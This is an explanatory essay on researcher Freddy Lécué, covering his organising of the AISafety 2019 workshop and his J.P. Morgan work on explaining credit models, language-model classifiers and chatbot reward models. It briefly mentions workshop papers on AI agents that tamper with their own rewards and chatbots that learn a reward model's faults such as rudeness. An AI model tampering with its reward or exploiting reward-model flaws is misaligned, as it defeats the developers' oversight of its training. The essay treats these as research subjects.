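AISafety 2019 was a workshop held in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019 as part of IJCAI, a large AI conference. EasyChair's *AISafety 2019* (2019), the call for papers, lists Lécué, of Thales in Canada, as one of eight organisers. The others included Huáscar Espinoza of the French atomic energy commission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. All eight also edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*.

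The organisers put ten questions to contributors. One was how features such as explainability, transparency and accountability "relate to, or contribute to" a system's safety, a question that Lécué's argument leaves open. The call also covered certification, runtime monitoring and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Some of the organisers had held a similar workshop, SafeAI 2019, at AAAI that January. None of the eight questions in its call, EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, mentions explainability. Both calls list 18 topics, and 17 are the same. In the call for Macao, "Explainable AI and interpretable AI" replaced "Effect of uncertainty in AI safety". Lécué may have been responsible for the change, since explanation was his subject and he was new to the group, but two or three others were also new, and the calls do not record who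 drafted what.

The change had little effect on the papers. There were 20, plus an invited paper by John McDermid and colleagues on assuring the safety of autonomous systems. Espinoza and colleagues grouped the main papers under safe learning, reinforcement learning, autonomous vehicles, and values, ethics and bias. Several dealt with AI agents that cause unwanted side effects or tamper with their own rewards, and Franz Wotawa wrote on the importance of system testing. Explainable AI appears in only one title, that of a poster by Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai on imputation, which means filling in missing data. Lécué contributed no paper, so the proceedings do not contain his answer to the question about explainability.

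The second day was for the AI Safety Landscape, an attempt to map the field. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues explain in the slides *AI Safety Landscape* that people working on AI safety lacked shared terms, and that they wanted broad agreement on its subfields, needs, practices and gaps. The first meeting aimed only for rough agreement on the field's scope and main categories. The University of York's *AI Safety 2019 Workshop* (2019) lists McDermid among the day's speakers.

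A second meeting was held at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020. Participants wanted an interactive guide for researchers, engineers and regulators, but had not decided whether it should be a wiki. They also debated whether to include AGI. One argument for including it was that some AGI safety problems, such as explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical, and that some of its problems would be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term. People from over a dozen organisations offered to help. Lécué is not among the eight people the slides list as behind the project.

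Macao is the only edition of AISafety or SafeAI that he is known to have organised. The two series have similar names and share many organisers, so they are easy to confuse. Lécué was not one of the five editors of the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, although he gave his tutorial at the same conference that day. He is not listed among the organisers or reviewers of SafeAI 2021, or among the editors of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022). He also did not edit the SafeAI proceedings of 2020 or 2023, or those of AISafety from 2020 to 2022. Thales stayed involved for a time without him. At SafeAI 2021, its researcher Juliette Mattioli gave an invited talk with Rodolphe Gelin of Renault on methods and tools for trusted AI.

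## Explaining credit models and language models at J.P. Morgan

At J.P. Morgan, Lécué worked on decisions that lenders already have to explain. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) cites two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which require a lender to give reasons when it turns down an application. Lenders usually comply by listing the few inputs that counted most against the applicant, such as a low credit score or recent missed payments.

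Banks also need to check that their models work. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, including statistical credit scores and AI models. It excludes generative AI, AI agents, simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

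In SR 26-2, regulators suggest interpretability measures as one practical way to check a model's design, but they don't require banks to explain their models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The duty to give applicants reasons is therefore a stronger motive for Lécué's research than the model-risk guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI.

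He co-wrote all five papers below but wasn't the first author of any, so it is hard to tell how many of the ideas are his.

### Are logistic models readable?

A lender could avoid post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argues for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She believes that explaining a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, tends to perpetuate bad practice and can do serious harm.

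But Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, found that even experts struggle to read logistic regression, a standard model of this kind. The following credit score adds invented inputs to their example of two people, Alice and Bob:

z = −2.20 + 1.61 × (missed payments) + 1.10 × (credit cards at their limit)

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Alice has no missed payments and no cards at their limit, so her risk is 10%. Bob has one card at its limit, so his is 25%. Each then misses a payment. Alice's risk rises to 36% and Bob's to 62%, so a lender that refuses anyone above 50% would refuse only Bob.

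The coefficient 1.61 is the same for both, but it applies to z and not to the risk, and few people could convert one to the other in their heads. Adding 1.61 to z multiplies the odds by e^1.61, about 5. Alice's odds of default go from 1 in 9 (one default for every nine repayments) to 5 in 9, a risk of 5/14, or 36%.

Dervovic and colleagues propose a linearised additive model, which replaces the curve in the second formula with a straight line:

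risk = 0.5 + z / 5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

This function has the smallest squared error of any made of three straight pieces. The lender only needs to divide the model's coefficients by 5.2 and adjust the constant, without retraining the model. The credit score becomes 0.08 + 0.31 × (missed payments) + 0.21 × (cards at their limit). A missed payment now adds 31 percentage points for everyone, taking Alice from 8% to 39% and Bob from 29% to 60%.

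To compare the two versions, the researchers surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at the bank and analysed answers from 36 people. Participants saw six scenarios, each with a two-input logistic model and its linearised version. Given the coefficients and one worked output, they had to predict whether changing an input would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much.

Participants gave more correct answers with the linearised model than with the logistic model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 16 percentage points for questions about the direction of the change, and 23 to 50 points for questions about its size. When asked about size with the logistic model, participants most often answered "don't know". Even so, most said neither model was easier to use.

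The researchers did not tell participants what kind of models these were. Anyone who knows that a model is logistic can get the exact answer with a calculator, so the survey probably overstates the difficulty for an informed analyst. It better tests what people learn from a list of coefficients alone. An ordinary applicant would probably do worse than these experts.

The linearised model also loses information lenders need, because it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. Most borrowers repay, so many applicants could score 0, although a lender would want to charge different rates for a 1% risk and a 6% risk. On data from Lending Club, a loan marketplace, linearised versions of two more complex models gave about 80% of cases a score of exactly 0 or 1.

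These results complicate Rudin's advice, because a simple formula can mislead skilled readers, but they don't support using black boxes. The paper's remedy is an even simpler model. If a lender makes its decisions with the linearised model, the coefficients fully explain those decisions. If it keeps the logistic model and shows applicants the linearised coefficients, it gives them a post-hoc explanation that is slightly wrong. Alice would expect a risk of 39% when the lender had calculated 36%.

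The accuracy figures also support Rudin. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Across public credit and bankruptcy datasets, additive models, which fit a separate curve to each input and add the results, scored only about 0.01 to 0.02 below XGBoost, a leading black-box method. Linearising them lowered the score by another 0.003. But plain logistic regression, the only kind of model in the survey, scored 0.34 below XGBoost. The study doesn't show whether people can read the curves in the accurate models.

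### Finding the main reasons for a refusal

*SHAP@k* is for lenders that use a black-box model anyway. Its experiments explain a five-layer neural network, and at least three of its four credit datasets also appear in the comparison by Dervovic and colleagues. Rudin would question whether a lender needs a neural network for these datasets.

The method estimates each input's Shapley value, its average effect over every order of adding the inputs. The German Credit dataset has 61 inputs, so a program has to work from random samples. After T samples for one input, its estimate has a margin of error of

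Z × σ / √T

where σ is the standard deviation of the samples and Z depends on the confidence required. To halve the margin, the program needs four times as many samples.

The usual approach is to continue until every margin is small. Kariyappa and colleagues observed that a lender only has to know which k inputs have the highest values, not the values themselves. Suppose a lender has to give two reasons, and its program has these (invented) estimates of how much each input raised the predicted risk:

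| Input | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Short credit history | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Recent applications | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

Missed payments are clearly among the top two, even though their range is the widest. The other could be debt or credit history, whose ranges overlap between 0.13 and 0.15, so the program takes more samples for those two inputs alone. It stops when the top of credit history's range is no more than a small tolerance, ε, above the bottom of debt's range. If the ranges shrink to 0.145–0.175 for debt and 0.10–0.14 for credit history, it can stop and report missed payments and debt.

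The program compares the input whose place in the current top k is least certain with the strongest candidate outside it. The method comes from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reported input has a value no more than ε below the true kth-highest value.

The experiments looked for the top four inputs, with ε = 0.005 and δ set to one in a million. The table shows how many times the program had to run the credit model for each explanation, on average:

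| Dataset | Inputs | Usual sampling | SHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

On the German Credit dataset, the time fell from 2.2 seconds to 0.15 seconds. Two seconds is fast enough for one refusal letter, so the method mainly saves money for lenders that send many letters or use a slow model.

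The one-in-a-million figure is probably optimistic. The ranges rely on a normal approximation, which is least reliable for very rare events. The program also checks them again after each round of samples, which makes it more likely to stop because of a chance result. The method doesn't put the top four in order. Like SHAP in general, it assumes that inputs are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of credit data.

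The choice of comparison matters more to an applicant. In these experiments, the program replaced missing inputs with those of one applicant the model had approved. A different approved applicant could produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both lists of reasons would be correct Shapley values, so a faster method doesn't help the lender choose between them.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* that post-hoc explanation is still central to how lenders govern credit-risk models. They consider using language models to explain credit models. Lécué and his colleagues instead worked on explaining the language models themselves.

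### Which words changed a prediction

Banks can also use language models to classify text, for example to find complaints among customers' messages. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) uses the way these models process text to identify which words led to a classification.

In most current language models, the computation at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A classifier built on such a model normally gives its answer after the last word, but a program can read off an answer at any earlier point with almost no extra computation. Suppose a positive score means "complaint" and a customer writes "The app is great but my card never arrived". The score might be 0 before the first word, −1.5 after "great", −0.5 after "but" and 2.0 at the end. Each phrase's attribution is the change in score from its start to its end: −1.5 for "The app is great",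 +1.0 for "but" and +2.5 for "my card never arrived".

This single-pass version measures each word's effect only in the order of the text, while a Shapley value averages over all orders. The multi-pass version gets closer to the Shapley value by hiding some words at random and repeating the process. If a text has six words and the program hides the second, one run gives predictions for five combinations: word 1; words 1 and 3; words 1, 3 and 4; and so on. Ordinary sampling would need five runs for this. The program chooses which words to hide so that the combinations occur about as often as the Shapley formula requires, then fits the attributions to the results.

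The researchers tested both versions on seven tasks, including film reviews, news topics and tweets about finance, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. They hid a whole text, then restored its words or sentences one by one, starting with the highest attributions. If the attributions are faithful, the model's probability for the correct class should rise quickly. They measured this rise by the area under the probability curve, where 1 is the best possible score.

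On film reviews, the multi-pass version scored 0.970, compared with 0.959 for Kernel SHAP, a standard method, and 0.855 for a random order. It had the best score on all seven tasks. The single-pass version was the best of the methods that need little computation on five of the seven tasks.

A second test restored the words with the most negative attributions first, so a lower score was better. The largest improvement was on emotions in tweets, where the score fell from 0.337 for the best earlier method to 0.214, a drop of 36%. The paper reports 57.5%, apparently because it divides by the new score instead of the old one.

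These tests measure faithfulness directly, which most of Lécué's knowledge-graph papers did not. But they favour methods like this one, because both hide words in the same way. A text full of gaps is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and its prediction partway through a text may differ from the one it would make if the text ended there. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The method also explains only classifications, so it can't show why a chatbot wrote a particular paragraph.

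Attributions can still help people catch mistakes. In one example, a model misclassified a review that criticized a film about Greyfriars Bobby, a famous Edinburgh dog, for using the wrong breed of terrier. Of the methods compared, only the multi-pass version identified the negative sentences.

### What reward models prefer

Lécué co-authored *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), a study of the reward models developers use to train chatbots. In a common method, the chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot can learn the reward model's faults. For example, a reward model that slightly favours rude answers could produce a rude chatbot.

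A single score from a reward model means little, because developers train it to compare answers. The researchers therefore explain why it prefers one answer to another, in three steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o picks out the words in both answers that relate to an attribute such as helpfulness, harmlessness or clarity.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in that respect and the rejected answer to be better, mostly by changing text around those words. It does this for 15 attributes.
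3. The reward model scores the new versions. If a worsened answer now scores below the rejected one, or an improved answer above the preferred one, the preference has flipped.

In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score, but it still beats the rejected answer. The preference flips when the preferred answer is changed to encourage cheating, so for this question the reward model is more sensitive to cheating than to vagueness. Repeating the process over hundreds of comparisons gives a flip rate for each attribute.

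The researchers applied the method to three small open-source reward models. On two of their three datasets, it found rewrites of both answers that flipped the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On the third, which had much longer answers, it did so in 33%. The two rival methods never exceeded 26%.

The models' training data also provided a useful check on the results. Only one of the three reward models had trained on a dataset about harmful requests, and it responded most distinctly to harmful changes on that dataset.

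The method then revealed that some reward models often prefer rude wording. GPT-4o often made answers less polite by inserting "the hell", turning "What do you mean?" into "What the hell do you mean?" Across 110 such pairs, the three small reward models preferred the rude version 51%, 56% and 75% of the time. Two larger models, each with 8 billion parameters and a high place in a public ranking, still preferred it 30% and 15% of the time. A developer could try to correct this by adding polite and rude pairs to the training data.

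Explanations of why a reward model made a particular choice are less well supported. In one case, two reward models both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. Jiang and colleagues conclude that one model did not account for privacy, because changes to tone and relevance flipped its preference. But the rewrite concerning private information also flipped it, so the model may have been sensitive to privacy as well as many other attributes.

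The labels are also approximate, because a rewrite meant to change politeness can change length or emphasis too, and the reward model might be responding to those. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model or a chatbot, so they haven't shown that their explanations help improve either.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Explaining one model's decision doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, again including Lécué (2024), studied language models that make predictions from tables, with each row written out as sentences. They fine-tuned 40 copies of one language model on 128 examples from German Credit, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance events in training. The copies had similar accuracy, averaging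 71%, but at least two of them disagreed about 17% of people. With 512 examples, the share was 23%. Any given pair of copies disagreed about only around 6% or 7% of people.

A refused applicant in that group could receive a faithful list of reasons for a refusal that depended on the random seed. To find such cases without training 40 models, the researchers take the numbers that represent a person inside one model and make about 30 slightly altered copies. They average the model's confidence across these copies, then subtract the average difference from the original confidence. If the original confidence is 0.9 and three copies give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, a warning that the prediction is unstable.

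This score usually predicted disagreement better than the model's own confidence. But on German Credit the two performed about equally well, so the case for using the score in lending is weaker than the paper's overall results suggest. Hamman and colleagues also tested the score on hospital readmissions, where 20% of predictions were confident but unstable.

### Looking inside the model

ML Anthology's list of Lécué's papers ends in 2025, so there may be newer work elsewhere. His methods at J.P. Morgan mostly involve changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. Progressive inference also uses predictions made partway through a text, but not the computations that produce them. His work on the neurons of image classifiers came closer to examining a model's internal computations.

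Others in finance are now looking inside language models. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) presents mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside a model and locate where they change. For the rude answers, developers would find the parts of the reward model that raise the score when "the hell" appears, switch them off, and check whether the preference for rudeness disappears. If it did, they would have evidence of the cause, and might find related faults that nobody had thought to test for. Input–output methods would miss these faults because they reveal only those that the chosen inputs trigger.

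Input–output methods work without access to a model's weights, which matters for banks because they often buy models from vendors that keep the details secret. Findings about a model's internals would also be of little use in a refusal letter until someone translated them into terms such as missed payments or debt.
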